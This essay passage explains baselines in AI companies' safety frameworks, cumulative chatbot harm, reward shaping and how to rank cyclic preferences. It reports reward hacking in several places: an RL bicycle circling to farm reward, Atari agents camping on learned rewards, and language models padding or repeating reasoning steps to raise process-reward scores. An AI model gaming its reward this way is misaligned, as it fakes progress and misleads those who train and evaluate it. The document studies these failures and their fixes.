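Putting the fence somewhere that stands out also helps. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes someone who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth ten minutes of lost sleep, and they will seem so again at 12:10. The player can stop by treating the choice as one between midnight and playing all night, since no later time is as natural a place to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman objected to a similar argument about the self-torturer on the grounds that a rational person could go one step past a plan and then stop. Their objection is weaker here because the player can predict that the same temptation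 will return every ten minutes, and Gandhi can predict that each pill will make the next one easier to accept.

### Marginal risk in AI companies' policies

AI companies also have to choose a baseline when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will use. Some refer to both marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, and absolute risk, which is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about their overall probability.

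The 2025 paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. It warned that with a post-AI baseline, each new model may seem to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

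The earlier numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that five companies each release four models, and each model adds 4 units of risk. Every release stays within a limit of 5 when compared with the models already on the market. But after the last release, the total risk is 80 units above the 2023 level, and each company has added 16 of them.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined policies that use competitors' models as the baseline. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under such a policy, a company could weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

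Anthropic argued that the extra risk from its own model would then be small, and OpenAI argued that its safeguards could no longer reduce the overall risk as much. These arguments are strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from another model, blocking the request achieves little. But as Williams and colleagues point out, this assumes that the terrorist knows about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both.

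The argument is weaker for accidents. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second chatbot that gives bad advice adds to the harm done by the first. A second model also adds to the risk of loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. A company also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, often with little information.

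A comparison with other models can leave nobody responsible. Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as reaching the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. If two available models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet this condition. Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal problem, in which someone works at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure there, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

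Competition is another motive, although the companies' frameworks don't state it. Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A competitor without such monitoring avoids this cost.

### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still listed as current in early December (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

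Anthropic now promises to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, and presents many stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has also dropped its commitment to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable.

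Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer the new policy. If Anthropic had kept both its promise to pause and the old exception for careless competitors, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

The current policy requires Anthropic's regular risk reports to estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The reports must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons also has a baseline that does not move with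 each release. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace a rare expert whom a team would otherwise need, for example if the team had only the best AI models of 2023.

These rules make a rising total harder to overlook but do not cap it. Anthropic commits to delaying highly capable models if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The commitment to stop is therefore weakest in the situation that prompted the rewrite, where several developers are close together and some are careless.

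OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows weaker safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. According to the text Williams and colleagues quote, OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition would stop two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other. But if a third company has no such rule, both could lower their safeguards to just above that company's.

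In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The 2025 version still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, applied the framework to a new model and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had never given a model before.

### Harm from acceptable outputs

Safety tests of individual answers can similarly miss harm that builds up over many conversations, because each answer can be acceptable on its own. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many conversations, the chatbot may keep confirming the same interpretation and learn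 which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider any other. Li and colleagues use "trajectory neglect" to mean the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use.

Adding up scores for the individual replies would not solve this problem. If a reviewer correctly gives each of twenty replies a harm score of zero, the total is also zero. The harm depends on how the replies combine and on their order. A request for personal information may be more persuasive after the user has started to trust the chatbot, and details the user shared for separate tasks may reveal much more together. The user's judgment may also change during the conversation, as Gandhi's does, so later requests partly reflect earlier replies.

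Evidence of such harm is still limited. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks of conversations with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. But in a four-week study that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use, the kind of use had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Repeated use can also help people, and one study found that AI companions reduced loneliness for a short time. Li and colleagues therefore present their argument as a reason to study long-term use, not as proof that it is harmful.

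### What a limit on the total costs

Enforcing a limit on the total requires a record of the past. For the agent with a cap of 50, a running total is enough. The inaction baseline requires more, because someone has to estimate what the world would be like now if the agent had never acted, which gets harder over time. For a chatbot, the record may consist of a person's most private conversations. Li and colleagues warn that a safety system that collects them could create a new privacy risk, and they recommend limits on what it stores and for how long. For the whole AI industry, the record would have to include information about safeguards, which companies often keep secret.

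The record also has to track the right quantity. Suppose an agent moves 4 units away from the baseline and then 4 units back. Under a cap on the sum of its steps, it has used 8 units, and repairing damage counts against it as much as causing damage. If the cap is instead on distance from the baseline, the agent has used none of it, which encourages repair but also gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

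People must also agree on a starting point. If someone resets the count after the agent's twelfth step, the agent may take twelve more, and the total reaches 96 units under a cap of 50. One proposed impact penalty resets the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the agent has no reason to undo the work it was rewarded for. This works if rewards are rare, but if the agent earns one at every step, the baseline also moves at every step and the total goes unmeasured. Any baseline date for measuring the risk from AI models is partly arbitrary. A 2023 baseline counts the risk from every later model, including those whose weights anyone can already download and no company can withdraw. Moving the baseline later means that the risk from models released before the new date counts as normal.

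Finally, enforcing a cap means refusing a step that seems harmless. The agent's thirteenth step changes its surroundings by 4 units, as much as the first, and may do far more good. Under a shared cap on AI risk, the company refused permission might have a safer model than those already on sale, and might never have released one before. A regulator could reduce this unfairness by giving each company its own share of the total, but would then have to decide the size of each share. A developer could also increase the agent's penalty per unit as the total rises, so that it takes the thirteenth step only if the benefit is large enough. That avoids a sudden stop at 50, but an agent that expects a large enough benefit from every step could still reach 80.

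## The learning bicycle that rode in circles

A limit on each step fails when nobody adds up the steps. Rewards for small steps can fail even though the agent adds up the rewards, because the highest total may come from a path that makes no overall progress. The standard example is a simulated bicycle from 1998.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The agent controlled the handlebars and could lean to one side. To learn balance, it received only one kind of feedback, a penalty when the bicycle fell over. Randløv reported in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) that the bicycle fell about 500 times, on average, before the agent could keep it upright for 1,000 seconds.

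Finding a distant goal is harder still. An untrained agent almost never gets there by chance, so a reward for arriving gives it nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add rewards for partial progress, which they call reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent whenever it rode closer to the goal and did not penalize it when it rode further away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In some later accounts it circled the goal, but in the original description, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), it circled its starting point.

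Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for riding a bicycle ten metres nearer to the goal and no penalty for riding ten metres away. Riding in a circle that goes ten metres nearer and back again then earns 10 per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000, and then the ride ends. The circling agent earns as much after 100 laps and can keep going. Discounting later rewards heavily would favour the straight ride, which earns its reward faster, but discounting them lightly would not.

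### Rewards that do not cancel

Klassen gives a smaller example of the same problem. Four positions lie in a row before the goal. Each move between them gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If it does not discount future rewards, it gets more total reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

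These bonuses act like cyclic preferences. If each bonus measures how strongly the agent should prefer the next position to the present one, the bonuses around the bicycle's circle add up to more than zero. Differences between scores assigned to the positions, like differences between Bradley-Terry scores, always add up to zero around a circle, so no set of scores could produce these bonuses.

The agent itself is consistent, however. It ranks whole rides by their total reward and picks the best. In the money pump, the agent with cyclic preferences loses money on every lap. Here the agent gains reward on every lap without doing what the designer wanted.

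### Rewarding differences in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bonus is simply the difference between the two potentials. In Klassen's example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back costs the agent 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

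To see why this works in general, consider a run through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$. The agent multiplies the second reward by $\gamma$ and the third by $\gamma^2$, so the three bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains, and after $T$ moves the total is

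$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues. The bonuses over an endless run therefore add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever route the agent takes. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the bonuses change the value of every plan by the same amount and do not affect which plan is best.

The same sum applies from any later state. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between the actions' values don't change. A nearly optimal plan therefore stays nearly optimal, which matters because learning rarely finds the perfect plan.

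The $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to forget, but without it the agent can gain reward by going in circles. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. If the designer rewards the agent with the plain difference in potential, it gains 10 and then loses 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so it gains 1 on the round trip. With the correct formula, it gains 9 and then loses 10, which is again discounted to 9, so it gains nothing.

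If runs end, every final state must also have the same potential, usually zero, because discounting may not have made its potential negligible by then. Suppose there is no discount and the bicycle's potential is the number of metres it has moved closer to the goal. The final bonus must then subtract 600 if the bicycle falls after 600 metres, or the full 1,000 if it arrives. Otherwise the agent could keep 600 after a crash, which might outweigh the penalty for falling.

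Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot safely add any other kind of bonus. Two routes with the same start, end and number of moves always get the same total from a potential-based bonus. If some other bonus adds 1 more to the first route, there could be an environment in which these routes are the only options and the original reward is higher by a half on the second. The bonus would then reverse the agent's choice.

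A designer who knows the environment has more freedom in choosing bonuses. On a one-way street, a flat bonus of 3 for every move forward does no harm, because the agent cannot go back to collect it again. The original proof assumed that the designer could not rule out any move, even a jump across the map. But Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based bonuses are still the only safe ones when the designer knows which moves are possible, provided that the agent might be able to choose among the states that can come next.

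### The likeness to a gradient

Randløv and Alstrøm's reward function rewarded the bicycle for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so the bicycle could collect reward by riding in circles. This is like adding up a hiker's climbs and ignoring her descents, which gives a positive total even when she ends where she started.

Jenner and colleagues make this comparison precise. In physics, a potential assigns a number to each point in space, and its gradient describes how that number changes from point to point. Physicists call gravity conservative because the work needed to carry a stone up a hill against it depends only on the starting and ending heights. In the reinforcement learning version, the states are the points and the possible moves are arrows between them. The gradient of a potential $\Phi$ assigns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the arrow from $s$ to $s'$,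 and adding up discounted rewards along a route corresponds to adding up work along a path. A reward is conservative if all endless routes from the same state have the same total discounted reward. Jenner and colleagues proved that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

The comparison also lets a designer test a proposed bonus without first guessing a potential. The designer totals the bonuses along each of two two-move routes with the same start and end, then subtracts one total from the other. For example, if there is no discounting and the route over a bridge gives bonuses of 3 and then 2, while the route through a ford gives 1 and then 5, the totals are 5 and 6, so no potential can produce this bonus. The difference is the counterpart of curl in physics. If it is zero for every such pair of routes, and any two moves from the same state can lead to a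 common state one move later, the bonus must come from a potential. Jenner and colleagues also show how to split any reward into a gradient and a remainder, much as the next section splits comparison data into scores and a cyclic part.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

Developers can also learn a reward from people who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The usual training method assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge clips by regret instead, meaning how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done.

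Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and the other shows two moves away from it. The agent collects −2 in both clips, so a judge who looks only at the reward collected would be indifferent. But each move away requires another move to undo it, so it falls 2 short of the best action. The regret, which is the total shortfall, is 4 for the clip that moves away and 0 for the other. Most people would surely prefer the clip that moves towards the goal.

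To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a simple game in which a van makes a delivery on a grid, with the rewards expressed in dollars. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people and measured how well each theory predicted the choices, using the same kind of loss that reward models minimise. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for reward collected, compared with 0.69 for giving each option a 50% chance. Regret's advantage is modest, and the players had learned the true rewards before they judged any clips, but the result supports the view that people consider where a clip starts and ends as well as what happens in between.

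### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but the training method assumes that they judge by reward collected, the network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*). The advantage of an action is its long-run value minus that of the best action in the same state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the example above, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2.

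Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm. The best action in every state gets a reward of 0 and every other action gets a negative reward, so no loop can produce a positive total. The advantage equals the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with each state's true long-run value as its potential, so Ng and colleagues' proof covers it.

The trouble comes from errors in the approximation. The clips in a comparison usually have the same length, so adding the same number to the score of every move does not change any prediction, and the data cannot determine that number. If the network adds 1.5 in the example, a move towards the goal scores 1.5 and a move away scores -0.5. Going forward and back then scores 1 in total, and the agent rides in circles again, although nobody designed a bonus for progress. If the network instead gives every loop a negative total, the agent will try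 to end the run, even in a task where it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, with artificial judges who always compared clips by regret. They varied the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the judges made random errors, across 1,080 runs. In each run, they gave the learned scores to two agents. One took the highest-scoring action in each state, which is the correct way to use an advantage. The other treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum over the future.

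The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of these, the most profitable loop predicted which agent did better: a loop with a positive total kept the second agent from finishing, and the second agent always finished when all loops had negative totals. In the other two runs, both agents were close to the best possible performance. The mistake was therefore harmless in most of these small worlds. A standard learning method even learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one, because the mistaken reward shows immediately whether an action was good.

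One fix is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, so that the best action always scores 0. This removed every difference between the two agents. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, since it could change the best behaviour if people had in fact judged by the reward collected. They prefer to include clips that continue after the end of a run, with every step after the end fixed at 0, which gives the network a reference point. In the experiments, this brought the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

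Chatbot training usually avoids the problem in another way, by treating each reply as a separate decision instead of adding up scores over a conversation. The chatbot therefore cannot get extra reward by repeating a loop of replies, but it could if developers began adding up scores across turns.

### When the reward is for being in a good place

A learned reward function is more dangerous if it rewards the agent for being in a promising state rather than for improving its position. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this in an environment with three states. In the first, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can move to the second, a stepping stone where it receives a reward of −1 per step. The stepping stone leads to a goal state with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the first state.

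Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and an attempt to leave the first state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always tries to move on averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives 5 for being on the stepping stone, because people rightly saw that it leads to the goal. Under this learned reward, always moving on averages about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone averages 5, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

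A potential-based bonus would not have this effect, because it would reward the agent for reaching the stepping stone, penalize it for going back, and give it nothing for staying there if rewards are not discounted. Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual training method can produce the harmful kind of reward when people compare single moves from the same state and judge them partly by what they expect to happen next.

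They also point to Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a boat race with hand-written rewards, an agent drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

### Padding in language models' reasoning

Similar incentives now arise when language models learn to solve problems step by step. Rewarding only the final answer gives little information about a long solution, so many developers use a process reward model, a network that scores each step. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models that learned to collect more reward by writing more steps.

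In one method that *ScalePRM* (2025) tested, the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution made up the rest. The models learned to split simple operations into many small steps. Suppose a solution has eight correct steps and two wrong ones, so 80% of its steps are correct. If the model splits the eight correct steps into 38, the share of correct steps rises to 95%, which adds 6 percentage points to the reward even though both errors remain.

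Other models repeated themselves or padded their output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to critique answers and was rewarded for matching the points people had made. Late in training, it wrote the same critique over and over. Its step-level reward rose while its reward for the final judgment fell. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a checker rewarded each sentence faithful to a source text, and the model added correct sentences that contributed nothing.

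Most of the repairs target the repetition directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* adds a penalty based on the most similar earlier sentence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) asks the grader to flag circular reasoning and subtracts 0.3 from a maximum reward of 1, unless the final answer is exactly right. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes judging a solution by its weakest step instead of the sum, so extra good steps add nothing. Such changes can overshoot. The same paper found that one way of calculating step rewards penalised longer solutions so heavily that the model put everything into a single step.

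None of these repairs uses a potential, but the theory suggests one. A model's text only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Padding increases the total reward because the model keeps the accumulated bonus when the solution ends. A developer could set the potential to the estimated chance that the solution will end correctly, and to zero once it has ended. A repeated step would then earn no bonus as long as the estimate stayed the same. Even if padding raised the estimate, the final step would cancel the gain.

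### What a potential requires

The designer still has to estimate how good each state is, though in some tasks a rough estimate is easy. Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid where each move earned a reward of -1 and succeeded 80% of the time. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had. This worked because the state included a record of the flags collected. Without it, the same position would have needed several different potentials.

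The ideal potential is the true long-run value of each state, but knowing those values would already solve most of the problem. For a half-finished proof or conversation, even a rough estimate may be hard to get. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation.

A poor estimate leaves the best plan unchanged, but it can make that plan harder to find. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common learning methods, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of each state's value. If the potential is based on straight-line distance and a river lies between the bicycle and the goal, the agent will at first treat the riverbank as a good place to be. With enough experience it will learn to look for a bridge, but training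 may stop before then.

A potential also cannot express a preference for one route over another. If the designer wants the bicycle to take the coast road for the view, a potential-based bonus will not help, because it adds the same total reward on every route. The preference has to go into the original reward. The traveller who enjoys each change of city has a reward of this kind, so going round in circles is the best plan for her. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent was rewarded in much the same way, although they wanted it to reach its destination.

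## Turning cyclic preferences into the nearest ranking

A potential function gives each state one number, so it works only if the designer has a single ranking of the states. When people's comparisons form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, so a designer who needs a ranking must override some of the comparisons. The two main methods for producing a ranking can give different results from the same data.

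Suppose people have compared three options many times, with these results:

| Preference | Strength (log-odds) | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 95% |
| B over C | 2 | 88% |
| C over A | 1 | 73% |

### Reversing the weakest preferences

One way to remove a cycle is to reverse preferences, changing as little as possible. Here, reversing any one preference is enough. Reversing C over A gives the ranking A, B, C; reversing B over C gives C, A, B; and reversing A over B gives B, C, A. The smallest change is to reverse the weakest preference, C over A, so the repaired ranking is A, B, C.

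*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) shows why log-odds are a natural weight for each reversal. If someone compares each pair once, the answers are most likely to match the ranking whose reversals have the smallest total log-odds. In the example, all three answers would match A > B > C 23% of the time, C > A > B 8% and B > C > A 3%.

Reversing the fewest preferences can be worse than reversing the weakest ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues with four options, C beats A by 25, A beats B by 15, A beats D by 8, D beats C by 6, B beats C by 5 and B beats D by 2. The ranking A, B, D, C reverses only the preference for C over A, which is the strongest at 25, while the ranking C, A, B, D reverses two preferences with a total strength of 11. In random tests, the ranking with the fewest reversals was not the most likely one in 15% of cases with four options and 64% of cases with 32.

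### Why many options are hard to rank

If each preference is an arrow from the better option to the worse, the minimum feedback arc set is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses the size of this set to measure how inconsistent a language model's comparisons are.

Breaking one cycle at a time may not find this set, because one arrow can belong to many cycles. A careless repair may also fail to remove the cycle it targets. Katja Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. The agent tries to break the cycle by lowering the value of oranges to that of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges and is indifferent between oranges and pears, but the cycle remains.

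Checking every possible ranking soon becomes impractical. Three options have six rankings, ten have 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion. Faster exact methods exist, but the computation they need still roughly doubles with each added option. Finding the nearest ranking is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

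Liu and colleagues found an exception that a computer can solve by sorting. It applies when each option can be given two numbers, $x$ and $y$, such that the strength of the preference for option 1 over option 2 is $x_1y_2 - y_1x_2$. Any three options meet this condition. In the example, A could be (1, 0), B (1, 3) and C (−1, −1). Each pair of numbers is an arrow on a plane, and a fourth, closing arrow, (−1, −2), makes them add up to zero. Laid end to end, the four arrows form a closed shape, and the best ranking is the order that gives it the largest area. Sorting the arrows anticlockwise by direction produces that order. A points at 0°, B at 72°, C at 225° and the closing arrow at 243°, so starting after the closing arrow gives A, B, C.

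Larger data sets rarely meet the condition exactly, but an approximation may be good enough. Liu and colleagues tested an approximation on 3,600 sets of comparisons in which language models judged seven systems. The approximation captured 89% of the total squared strength of the preferences.

### Several nearest rankings

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by niplav, studies the same repair for preferences without strengths. Its proposed algorithm goes through every possible ranking and counts how many arrows it would have to add or remove to reach that ranking. Filling in a missing preference takes one edit, and reversing a preference takes two. The algorithm keeps the ranking that needs the fewest edits.

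Often several rankings tie for nearest. If someone prefers A to B and has no preferences about C, then C can go first, in the middle or last without contradicting that preference. In a larger example with seven options and seven preferences, five of which form a cycle, 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings tie for nearest.

In a longer post, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav proved that these nearest rankings are exactly the ones that result from removing a minimum feedback arc set and then filling in the gaps in every consistent way. The problem is therefore NP-hard too. The post also counts the nearest rankings for every possible pattern of arrows among up to five options, and for random samples with six and seven:

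| Options | Average number of nearest rankings | Patterns with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 4% |

niplav had thought the average more likely to fall than to rise as options were added. But the table probably overstates the problem for real comparison data. In a random pattern, about half the pairs have either no arrow or one in each direction, so they give no reason to rank one option above the other. Data in which every pair has a clear winner would leave fewer ties, and different strengths would break most of the rest.

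### Fitting scores by least squares

The other method keeps the strengths and looks for the scores that fit them best. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, choose the scores that minimise the sum of the squared errors. In the example, this sum is

$$(s_A - s_B - 3)^2 + (s_B - s_C - 2)^2 + (s_C - s_A - 1)^2$$

The three score differences must add up to zero around the cycle, whereas the observed strengths add up to 6. The errors therefore have to add up to 6 whatever the scores are. A sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when its parts are equal, so the best fit leaves an error of 2 on each arrow. This error is the cyclic part of the preferences:

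| Preference | Observed strength | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

A's score is one unit above those of B and C, which tie. This split into score differences and a cyclic part is called the Hodge decomposition. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared strengths add up to the total squared strength, of which 12/14, or 86%, is cyclic.

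The scores are easy to compute even with many options. If people have compared every pair, an option's score is the sum of its strengths against the others, counting losses as negative, divided by the number of options. A beats B by 3 and loses to C by 1, so its score is 2/3. B and C each have a score of −1/3. If some pairs haven't been compared, a computer has to solve a set of linear equations, which is still fast. If the comparisons connect all the options, the fitted scores are unique once the designer fixes their average, though options may still tie.

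### The disagreement over B and C

People choose B over C 88% of the time, and reversing the weakest preference puts B above C. Least squares ties them because it also uses indirect evidence. C beats A by 1 and A beats B by 3, which suggests that C should beat B by 4. With three options, least squares gives the direct comparison twice as much weight as the indirect one, so B's direct lead of 2 cancels C's indirect lead of 4.

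If C beat A by 1.5 instead of 1, least squares would rank C above B rather than tying them. The first method would still reverse the weakest preference, C over A, and keep B above C.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can give yet another answer. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, it ranks options by their average win rates, which are 61% for A, 46% for B and 43% for C, so B ranks slightly ahead of C. Least squares on log-odds puts more weight on B's heavy loss to A, because log-odds magnify differences between extreme win rates, such as 88% and 95%.

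The better answer depends on its use. If a system must choose between B and C, overriding a direct preference of 88% is hard to justify. If it needs scores that predict all the comparisons as well as possible, the indirect evidence matters too. But with a cyclic share of 86%, no scores will predict them well. The least-squares scores imply that people choose A over B 73% of the time instead of the observed 95%, and C over A 27% of the time instead of the observed 73%.

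Neither method always preserves the order of options that were already ranked consistently. If someone ranks fruits consistently and dairy products consistently but has cycles across the two groups, repairing the whole set can change the order of the fruits. In niplav's samples with seven options, the largest consistent groups kept their order 93% of the time under the fewest-edits method and 83% under least squares. The fewest-edits method guarantees that if every option in one group beats every option in another, the whole first group stays on top. niplav suspects that least squares does the same and found no exception, but has not proved it.

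### What the cyclic share means

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the error a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The scores explain most of the comparisons if the error is small, but the data may have no meaningful overall ranking if it is large. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021) uses a similar measure, the cycle ratio, to judge how well scores fit people's reported rankings.

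Preferences can have a large cyclic share without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, give an example equivalent to one where A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by only 1. These preferences are transitive, but if scores explained everything, A would beat C by 4. The cyclic part is 1 on each arrow and makes up a third of the total squared strength. When the fitted scores are evenly spaced, as they are here, three options form a cycle only if the cyclic share is above two thirds.

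The location of the cycles also matters. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable only between the groups, so a designer could use it to reject bad options but not to pick the best one.

### Noisy and missing comparisons

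Random error makes preferences look more cyclic than they are. Ten options form 45 pairs, but their scores have only nine independent differences. If people answered at random and every pair had the same amount of noise, the best-fitting scores would account for about a fifth of the noise, and the other four fifths would look cyclic.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, correct for this by assuming at the start that most of the cyclic part is close to zero. The estimate moves away from zero only where the data strongly support a nonzero value. They tested the model on simulated data with a substantial cyclic part, ten options and 20 comparisons per pair. Its 95% intervals contained the true strength of a preference 92% of the time, compared with 36% for a Bradley-Terry model.

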